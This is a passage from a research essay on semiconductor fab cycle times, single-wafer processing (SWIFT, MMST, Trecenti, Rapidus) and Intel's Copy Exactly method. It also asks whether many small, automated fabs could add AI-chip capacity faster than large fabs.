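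SWIFT's main weakness was unreliable equipment, so the team added storage points to keep one stopped machine from immediately halting the rest. IBM was convinced enough to plan a new automated line for its next generation of computers, but it cancelled those computers in 1975. Some of the equipment intended for them went to another fast line at East Fishkill.

Texas Instruments tried a far more complex process in its Microelectronics Manufacturing Science and Technology (MMST) programme, which the US military funded until it ended in 1993. The process had about 150 steps, according to *MMST manufacturing technology* (Barna, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1994). *Fast-cycle-time single-wafer IC manufacturing* (Breedijk, Schaper and colleagues, 1994) describes a "minifactory" of 34 single-wafer machines, which used lamps to heat one wafer at a time instead of batch furnaces. Sensors inside many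 of the machines measured the wafer during processing, and a central computer used the readings to adjust some of the steps.

The programme made chips with 13 masks and 0.35-micrometre features in less than 72 hours. *Exploring the limits of cycle time for VLSI processing* (Doering and Reed, 1994) gives a theoretical cycle time of 17.5 hours, presumably for a wafer that never queues. The machines were changing the wafer for only 9.4 hours. Doering and Reed thought a fab without queues could make advanced chips in about two hours per mask. At that pace, a current chip with 70 masks would take about six days.

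These demonstrations did not show what such a line would cost in normal production. Wood (1997), in *Cost and cycle time performance of fabs based on integrated single-wafer processing*, compared simulations of a conventional fab and an alternative. The alternative did all its heating on single-wafer machines, joined machines into clusters where practical and measured wafers inside them. It had about half the cycle time at roughly the same cost per wafer, but it needed both the single-wafer machines and the clusters to achieve this. Wood based the hypothetical fabs on a survey of chipmakers and equipment suppliers.

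### Japan's mini-fabs and Trecenti

Japanese companies became interested in fast lines when they moved from memory to specialised chips for consumer electronics. A product might sell only 10,000 units at first. In *Minifab operations for SoC production* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004), Takeshi Hattori of Sony calculated that 10,000 chips would need only 6 to 12 wafers of 300 millimetres, too few to fill a standard lot.

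In 2001, Katsuya Okumura of Tokyo University and Kunihiro Mitsutake of Toshiba proposed an "agile minifab" for this market. It would process 100 lots a month and cost $83 million, compared with $830 million for a conventional fab, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Minifab key to low-cost chip production*. They assumed that the conventional fab would process ten times as many lots, so the minifab would have reduced the smallest sensible investment but not the cost per unit of capacity.

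The minifab would use single-wafer or small-lot machines, each able to run several processes. With only about 50 lots in the line, an ordinary computer could simulate the whole fab in a minute, so managers could change the schedule almost immediately after a breakdown. Okumura and Mitsutake also wanted to write patterns with electron beams, but found that the writing would have to become 20 to 30 times faster.

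Two research projects worked on these ideas. HALCA, a three-year project that had government funding and included equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron, aimed to cut a fab's energy use by 60% and reduce the number of etching machines from nine to five by making each one do several jobs. One of its new furnaces took 25 wafers instead of 100 or more, so a single lot could fill it. DIIN, which had a six-year budget of ¥12.5 billion, planned to use lots of five wafers and aimed to cut the time from the start of design to a finished chip from 400 days to 12.5 days.

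Yamaguchi, a manager at Tokyo Electron, supported mini-fabs but warned that they would generally have longer cycle times than large fabs. A mini-fab saves money by having fewer machines, so each machine has to be kept busier, and queues grow. Larger fabs also had shorter queues in Rose's simulations. Yamaguchi also worried that a mini-fab would sell too few chips to cover its overheads.

Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture between Hitachi and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, applied single-wafer processing to a full 300-millimetre fab in Hitachinaka, Japan. Its engineers had to invent some of the chemistry for cleaning wafers quickly one at a time. Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* reports that the fab could process a chip in one day per mask, and that its record for a 25-layer chip was 5.8 days. The article relies on Dean Strausl, a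 consultant who had visited the fab and had previously accepted the industry's usual 90 to 120 days as unavoidable.

Trecenti showed that single-wafer processing could work in a commercial fab with modern machines, which neither SWIFT nor MMST had done. But Trecenti didn't stay independent, and its fab became part of Renesas, a large Japanese chipmaker. Hattori was enthusiastic about mini-fabs, but Sony started its own 300-millimetre production in 2000 with mostly conventional equipment because the cheaper, slower machines he wanted weren't available.

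### What large fabs adopted

Single-wafer machines often cost more for the work they do. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* lists lower throughput on some tools and more complex equipment among their drawbacks. They can also be slower to process a full lot of wafers. A machine that takes 12 minutes to heat each wafer needs five hours for a lot of 25, the same time as a furnace that can treat four or more lots together.

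Strausl also pointed out that a working fab has to test its process again each time it replaces a batch step, while Trecenti could design its process around single wafers from the start. For a large foundry, switching would likely have shortened customers' wait without increasing monthly output. Most buyers of high-volume chips probably cared more about price than about waiting time.

Large fabs have still adopted many of SWIFT's methods, including central transport systems, computer control, handlers that lift wafers with moving air, and sensors that adjust the process while it runs. Helms (2000), in *Fab Automation*, estimates that the industry was 60% of the way to single-wafer processing by 1993. Texas Instruments, where Helms led silicon research, then took less than 18 hours per mask layer with ordinary 25-wafer lots. In 2024, the fastest fabs took about 19 hours per layer and the average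 was 36, for much more complicated chips. Trecenti's normal pace of a day per layer would no longer be exceptional.

Fabs can also move an urgent lot, known as a hot lot, to the front of every queue. This gives a customer with a new design a short cycle time without a special factory. It works only for a small share of lots, because each hot lot delays the other lots in the fab.

### Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to build a leading-edge fab that processes every wafer one at a time. Its 2-nanometre process is based on IBM technology, and its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, previously ran Trecenti. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises a cycle time of 50 days instead of the usual 120, and 15 days for hot lots.

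The promised cycle time of 50 days is close to an old prediction. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a presentation by a Rapidus executive, includes a simulation that Koike published in 2000. The simulation appears to show that processing every wafer singly would cut cycle time by 40%, and that also reducing lots from 25 wafers to 13 would bring the total cut to 60%. A 60% cut would shorten a 120-day cycle to 48 days.

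The table compares these promises with earlier results. It assumes 70 masks for current chips.

| Line | Masks | Cycle time | Hours per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 1974–75 | 4 | About 20 hours | 5 |
| MMST, by 1993 | 13 | Under 72 hours | Under 5.5 |
| Trecenti's record | 25 | 5.8 days | 5.6 |
| Average fab, 2024 | 70 | 105 days | 36 |
| Fastest fabs, 2024 | 70 | 55 days | 19 |
| Rapidus's promise | 70 | 50 days | 17 |
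| Rapidus's promise for hot lots | 70 | 15 days | 5.1 |

For ordinary lots, Rapidus would be only slightly faster than the best existing fabs. To keep its more ambitious promise for hot lots, it would have to match the fastest pace of the earlier lines while making a chip with almost three times as many masks as Trecenti's.

Single-wafer processing hasn't removed Rapidus's need for a large, expensive fab. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that the company plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, slightly more than a standard leading-edge module. Rapidus needs roughly ¥5 trillion (about $32 billion) to reach stable production. That is $1.3 million per monthly wafer of capacity, near the bottom of the range for a standard module, although the money also has to cover process development.

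Rapidus built its first line quickly, breaking ground in September 2023 and producing working 2-nanometre test transistors by July 2025. Turning those transistors into circuits has been harder. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had missed a summer deadline for SRAM, the memory built into processors, and was struggling to control particles in its cleanroom. Tom's Hardware wondered whether the fab's new grid system for moving wafers was contributing to the contamination, but thought it couldn't explain the SRAM failure by itself.

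Sixteen months had passed since the first transistors, enough time for almost ten rounds of test wafers at 50 days each. Either the pilot line hasn't been running that fast, or quick feedback hasn't been enough to solve the problem. TSMC had a yield above 50% on a large SRAM test chip in April 2023 and still needed about two and a half years to begin volume production.

In December, Rapidus postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later but kept its March 2028 target for others, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company said potential customers' technical demands had increased. The delayed chips are the high-performance versions for AI, according to UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, citing Nikkei. Rapidus would first make only a small volume of standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots.

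Rapidus also needs customers. By July 2026 none had committed to a large order, although Koike said more than 60 companies were in talks. An executive quoted anonymously in Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) said his company couldn't move everything to Rapidus because it might not be able to return to TSMC. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expected demand from companies whose orders are too small to get priority at TSMC. These companies might value a fast fab, but Rapidus would need many of them to fill a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month.

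### What a shorter cycle time buys

Cutting a new fab's cycle time from three months to one and a half brings its first finished wafers forward by six weeks. That is useful to a company short of chips, but six weeks is only 3 to 4% of the three to five years that TSMC's Wei estimated for building a fab and ramping it up.

Faster yield learning could save much more time. Rapidus hopes to reach a commercial yield on a new design in three to six months instead of about a year, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. Measuring every wafer separately should help, because engineers can change a setting on one wafer and check the result before applying the change to the rest.

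Suppose a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month needs eight rounds of test wafers to raise its yield steadily from 30% to 65%. This takes two years with a three-month cycle time and one year if the fab halves it. Over the two years, the faster fab produces as many additional good dies as 65,000 wafers would at 65% yield. That is more than twice the number of extra wafers it finishes by reducing its work in progress. The example overstates the gain because a new fab doesn't start at full capacity, and engineers can find many faults before a wafer is finished and run several experiments at once. But it shows how a short cycle time can increase useful output without increasing wafer starts.

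Having fewer wafers in progress also limits the damage from a hidden fault. If a machine early in the process goes wrong and only the final test reveals it, up to 60,000 wafers could carry the fault with a three-month cycle time. Halving the cycle time would reduce that maximum to 30,000.

Shorter cycle times also help chip designers. In the earlier estimate, finding a fault in an AI processor, fixing it and making new chips took 30 weeks. Cutting the fab's cycle time from 120 days to 50 would reduce that to 20 weeks, which would save much more time than eliminating photomasks. But a revision needs only a few test wafers, and a large fab can already rush those through as hot lots.

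## How much sooner small fabs could add AI chips

A shorter cycle time brings a new fab's first wafers forward by weeks, but building the fab and ramping it up takes years. Small fabs can add AI chips sooner only if they take less time to build and ramp up, or if a company can build them in such quick succession that their combined output overtakes that of large fabs started at the same time.

### From permits to full production

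A fab's location currently affects how long it takes to build more than the building's design does. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, cited a very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months to build, Semiconductor Digest reports. American fabs take 38 months from permitting and design to the first wafer starts, and European ones take 34. Blaschitz credited Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. Crews there build fabs so often that their drawings leave out half of the detail Western crews need.

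McKinsey Global Institute estimates that a simpler 28-nanometre fab takes 12 to 16 months from the start of construction to initial production in Taiwan and mainland China, and about 24 months or more in the United States and Europe. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2021 study by VerWey of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which found a similar range of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. To meet its target of first chips by late 2027, reported by Peddie in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, Terafab would have to build its American site as quickly as the fastest Asian builders.

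TSMC's Wei allows one to two years for a fab to ramp up after first production. An American fab that takes 38 months to start its first wafers would need 56 months in total if the ramp took 18 months.

Published figures rarely separate the stages between the start of construction and first production, so the table gives one range for all of them.

| Stage | Large fab today | One small fab | Hundreds of small fabs |
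|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | A few months or more, partly during construction | Shorter if the design is finished | Permits for every site |
| Shell | Part of the 12 to 24 months or more from construction to first production | Much shorter if prefabricated | More foundations, but crews can work in parallel |
| Cleanroom and utilities | Part of the same period | Shorter with sealed tools | Possibly more connections in total |
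| Tool delivery | Weeks to over a year, mostly during construction | Unchanged with standard tools | Longer if suppliers can't keep up |
| Installation | Part of the same period | Shorter with small, complete tools | Many more tools to install |
| Qualification | At least one cycle time, often several months | Shorter if the line is fast | Repeated on every line |
| Yield ramp | 12 to 24 months | Longer, with fewer test wafers | Short for copies of a proven line |

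These stages overlap, so shortening one doesn't always make the fab open sooner. If a prefabricated building is ready after 12 months but the scanner arrives after 18, the fab opens no sooner than if the building had taken 18 months.

Prefabrication helps most with the shell. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, equivalent to 7,500 to 10,000 people working full time for two years. A factory can make walls and rooms while a crew prepares the ground, which is how Nanotronics hopes to set up a Cubefab in less than a year. But builders of large fabs already use some of these methods. McKinsey calls the construction process "highly modular" and says permits add only a few months, partly because companies can obtain them while they build.

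If prefabrication took six months off the 56-month American schedule, the owner would save 11% of the time. Building at Taiwan's pace would save about 18 months, or 32%, with no change to the fab's design. (The real difference may be smaller, because the 20 months in Taiwan may not include all of the permitting and design.)

Removing the cleanroom would save some construction time, but a large fab would still need roughly 100,000 tool connections. A Minimal Fab tool needs only four. At the developers' claimed speed, about 270 Minimal Fab lines would match the wafer area of a standard module, and they would need about 54,000 connections. If matching the module took 2,500 lines of 21 tools, as in the InchFab estimate, they would need 210,000 connections at four per tool. These connections would be simpler, and a crew or robot could make them quickly, but the total work might not shrink.

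Standard machinery arrives within weeks of an order, while specialised equipment can take more than a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles by Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. A small fab that buys the same specialised machines as a large one waits as long for them. A small fab that uses different, smaller tools could get them sooner if a factory already makes them in volume.

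Engineers then qualify the fab by testing each tool and then the whole process. Even if every test succeeds, they have to wait one full cycle time for the first finished wafers. With an unproven process, qualification and the yield ramp can take longer than construction. Rapidus went from breaking ground to working test transistors in 22 months, but its target for volume production is 32 months after that. Faster construction would have done little to shorten those 32 months.

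### Copying a fab that already works

A company might avoid most of this delay by copying a production line that already works. Intel's Copy Exactly method is the best-documented example.

In the 1980s, Intel's yield fell each time it moved a new process from development to a factory, and took time to recover. According to Intel (1998), managers called this dip the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve. Engineers at each factory had been changing the machines and recipes to improve them, so each factory had to solve its own problems. In one process generation, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and matching the original yield took about a year. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) concluded that uncontrolled innovation by engineers can limit output during the move to production.

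Copy Exactly bans most of these changes. A new factory copies everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of each pipe and the number of bends in it. Engineers then compare the copy with the original at four levels:

- the inputs to each machine, such as gas flow and temperature
- the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film
- small test structures
- the finished chips

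If something doesn't match, they look for the cause rather than compensate with a change elsewhere. Later improvements go into every factory at almost the same time.

The first two factories that Intel built this way, for its 0.5-micrometre process, matched the yield of the development fab. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal lines, engineers had only a few known differences and possible copying mistakes to check, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe. Two generations later, new factories routinely matched the original yield from their first wafers. Intel still says its processes are "transferred identically" from a development fab to each factory.

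These are Intel's own accounts but still good evidence that a second fab can skip much of the yield ramp. They support numbering up, because a company with one good small line could start the next hundred lines near the same yield. Tools that arrive complete from a factory might also be easier to copy than pipes that a crew bends and joins at each site.

However, Intel copied processes that already worked, and it warned against using the method on a process still in development. The builder of a new kind of small fab would first have to get one line working, no matter how quickly it could build the rest.

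Exact copying also conflicts with one of the main arguments for small units. Dahlgren and colleagues expected a company to improve its design with each batch it built. Under Copy Exactly, the company would have to fit each improvement to every existing line, or let the lines diverge and lose the benefit of shared experience. Updating a recipe on 270 lines is easy, but replacing a pump on each of them is a lot of work. The company could instead freeze the design for a few hundred lines at a time, but it would then learn more slowly.

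Intel also found it hard to build many fabs at once. In the 1990s it expected to need two new fabs a year by the end of the decade. It said the difficulty of choosing sites, building on them and finding enough staff and managers was a reason to move to larger wafers, which would let it build fewer fabs. A company with hundreds of small fabs would have to put most of them on a few large sites or automate much of this work.

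### Scarce scanners or an unproven process

Small fabs that use EUV lithography scanners would compete with large fabs for the few that ASML makes. Avoiding EUV would require another process for making leading-edge chips, and nobody has one in volume production.

Spreading scarce scanners across small fabs could reduce the total number of chips made. In the earlier example, 34 scanners support 100,000 wafers a month in one large fab but only 68,000 in 34 small ones. If the small fabs opened a year earlier, they would finish 816,000 wafers before the large fab started. The large fab would then make 32,000 more each month and catch up after just over two years. An early start helps someone who needs chips urgently, but it doesn't make up for idle scanners over the life of a fab. It also requires ASML to deliver the scanners a year earlier, because even a prefabricated fab can't make chips without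 them.

A small fab that avoids EUV scanners has to wait for an alternative to be ready. Electron-beam machines are too slow at their current price, and X-ray and atom-beam machines are still in development. Even if automation let one of these alternatives mature in five years, rather than the 12 that EUV needed, a large American fab started today would reach capacity sooner, after 56 months, and wouldn't depend on a new invention.

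The dilemma would be less severe if scanners became plentiful, but large fabs could buy the extra ones too.

### Memory and packaging

More logic wafers don't add AI chips unless the industry can also supply the memory and packaging. At the yields assumed earlier, a new module starting 20,000 leading-edge wafers a month would make enough dies for about 380,000 accelerators. If each packaging wafer holds eight large packages, those accelerators would need 47,500 packaging wafers a month. That is about two-thirds of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025, and AI chips were already using almost all of that total.

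Packaging companies can probably expand in time, because CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. Memory is harder to expand, because it comes from even larger fabs than logic does. A company can't use 380,000 more accelerators a month until someone makes the memory stacks for them, so a small logic fab that opened a year early could spend that year stockpiling dies.

Small fabs could in principle make the memory too, but a high cost per wafer would be a greater disadvantage in memory than in AI processors, because memory makers compete mainly on cost.

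### How quickly many small fabs could add up

Suppose a company has a finished design for a small fab with the output that Minimal Fab's developers claimed, the equivalent of 75 standard wafers a month. It would need 267 of them to match a module that processes 20,000. At a steady pace of one a month, that would take 22 years, so it has to build them faster and faster. If it starts at one a month and the build rate doubles every D months, the number of fabs it has built after t months is

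fabs = (D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t ÷ D) − 1)

The table shows how many months it takes to reach a given capacity. The last column is for fabs that process only eight standard wafers a month, the estimated rate for an InchFab-sized line running a 1,000-step process.

| Build rate | 75-wafer fabs, to reach 20,000 a month | 75-wafer fabs, to reach 100,000 a month | 8-wafer fabs, to reach 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
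| Doubles every year | 48 months | 75 months | 86 months |
| Doubles every six months | 30 months | 44 months | 49 months |

The growth of the build rate matters more than the size of each fab. If the build rate doubles every six months, using fabs with about a ninth of the output delays reaching the same capacity by only 19 months. The company would be building 32 fabs a month by month 30, and six months later it would have matched the output of a second module.

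These times start when the company begins delivering fabs, and they assume each one works immediately. Allowing a year for installation, qualification and ramp-up raises the 30 months to 42 and the 48 months to 60. By Wei's estimates, a large module takes 36 to 60 months to build and ramp, so the small fabs would match the first module's capacity about when a large-fab company could finish it.

Small fabs could pull ahead after that if their build rate kept doubling. But a company that wanted 100,000 wafers a month could start five large modules at once and have them all after 36 to 60 months. Small fabs would need 56 months to reach that capacity, even if their build rate doubled every six months. Their builder would have a lasting advantage only if it could increase its output faster than construction firms and tool makers could increase theirs.

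The example also counts only wafer area. If the small fabs ran a process three generations old, their chips would need about 1.7 times the area for the same computing. That would add only about four months if capacity doubled every six months, but the chips would also use about 2.6 times the power for as long as they ran.

### What writers on AI-driven growth say about fabs

People who forecast AI-driven industrial growth often discuss how long fabs take to build, but they say very little about small fabs or other alternatives.

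Sceptics of fast AI progress cite construction times as evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that an order for about 10 million AI processors would take three to five years to fill, because TSMC would have to build fabs and its suppliers would have to make the tools. An order for a billion would also require more engineers, power plants and "tools to build the tools". *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) found no research that gave a time frame for a loop in which AI automates the production of its own computers.

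*GATE* assumes that a normal expansion of the supply chain for AI computing takes two years. The cost of expanding rises with the fourth power of the pace, compared with the square for ordinary capital, so doubling the pace multiplies the cost by 16 instead of four. The two-year figure comes from conventional fabs, so it doesn't show how quickly a new kind of fab could add capacity.

The most optimistic estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. He mentions chip fabs once, in a list of industrial equipment, and doesn't discuss their design.

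Binder's calculation also doesn't allow extra time for building fabs. According to the appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he uses one delay for buildings and another for everything else, so an EUV scanner has the same delay as a truck. He estimates how much capital each industry needs using figures for about 70 broad sectors, so chipmaking gets the figure for its whole sector. This is reasonable for estimating the growth of a whole economy, but it can't establish how quickly the number of AI chips could grow.

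One reader questioned this in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suggesting that leading-edge chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding production. Another reader thought EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that older processes would be much easier. This comment about older processes is the closest the exchange comes to discussing an alternative to the gigafab, and it doesn't mention smaller fabs.

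Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Binder about the series. The topics listed for the interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, include why a fast-growing economy would want "cheap, disposable, infrastructure". A mass-produced fab could be an example, but fabs aren't on the list.

Binder's method still leads to a strong economic argument for fast fabs. Money spent on an unfinished factory produces nothing, and in a fast-growing economy it could have been multiplying elsewhere. If the economy grows at a continuous rate g and the money waits an average of w years, the effective cost is

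effective cost = price × e^(g × w)

Binder estimates that the average wait is half the construction time, because the owner spends the money gradually. The wait is then 1.5 years for a fab that takes three years to build, and 0.25 years for one that takes six months. At a growth rate of 0.8, close to the one Binder calculates, the faster fab would be equally good value at 2.7 times the cost per unit of capacity. If capital costs 10% a year, as it might today, the faster fab could cost only 13% more.

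In the earlier example with 50 rarely used types of machine, a 2,000-wafer fab cost about three times as much per wafer as a 20,000-wafer one. A fully automated economy might therefore accept almost that much more per wafer for a fab that took six months to build. The calculation overstates the benefit, because machines are most of a fab's cost and many of them arrive late in construction, so the money is tied up for less than half the construction time. It also assumes that somebody can install a leading-edge process in six months.

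Better chip designs can provide more computing without new fabs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists AI designing better chips for existing manufacturing processes as one feedback loop, and calls the time it takes to go once around a loop its "generation time". By the earlier estimate, a new design takes about 65 weeks (15 months) to reach finished chips, compared with 56 months for a new American fab. Even if small fabs became much faster to build, the industry could probably still improve its chip designs more often than it could add a round of fabs.

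### What automation would change

Automation could shorten almost every stage of building a small fab, but it would also help large fabs, sometimes more. Construction is the clearest example. Robots could work around the clock on a site that now needs thousands of people, and Binder thinks an automated economy might build ordinary factories in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days with human crews. If robots built the shell of a gigafab in six months, a prefabricated small fab would lose much of its advantage.

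Software already helps large fabs. Exyte's Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a detailed computer model of the fab before construction. A programme from ISES (2025), a semiconductor industry group, describes how Intel uses similar models of its machines and buildings to find problems that could reduce yield. Small fabs could use the same software, but large fabs collect more data for it.

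Some of these improvements need no construction. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) associates AI in fab operations with about 3 to 5% more equipment throughput in selected uses. If a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month raised its whole output by 5%, it would add as much capacity as about 67 small fabs that each start 75 wafers a month. The real gain would be smaller unless the improvement applied to the machines that limit the fab's output. Wang also cautions that designing chips faster doesn't shorten the time a fab needs to make them.

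Cheaper machines would help both large and small fabs. Intel planned to cut the time and cost of installing and qualifying tools in its first 300-millimetre fabs by 30%, by giving suppliers standard guidelines. If robots installed the tools and AI systems tested them, a large fab with 2,000 tools would save more time than a small fab with 50, because it has more to install.

Process development would also get faster, but engineers and AI systems would both have to wait for test wafers. Suppose a new process needs 20 rounds of experiments, each with three months in the fab and one month of analysis, for a total of 80 months. Reducing the analysis to a day would still leave about 61 months. If the wafers also ran on a line with a two-week cycle time, the total would fall to about ten months. This assumes that the line could run the process and that the experiments needed complete wafers. A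 small, fast line could therefore be very useful for developing a process, even if the company then used the process in large fabs.

Automation helps small fabs more than large ones where the main obstacle is the number of separate tasks people have to do. A company with hundreds of sites needs someone to repair each line, order its supplies and investigate its faults, and AI systems and robots could do this without a full staff at every site. They could also help a company like Fab2 develop its own machines.

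To benefit from this, a small-fab company would still need a process that prints leading-edge circuits. If automated engineers developed one, large-fab companies could copy it, buy it or develop their own. The small-fab company would stay ahead only as long as it could build new lines faster than its competitors could install the new machines in their existing large fabs.
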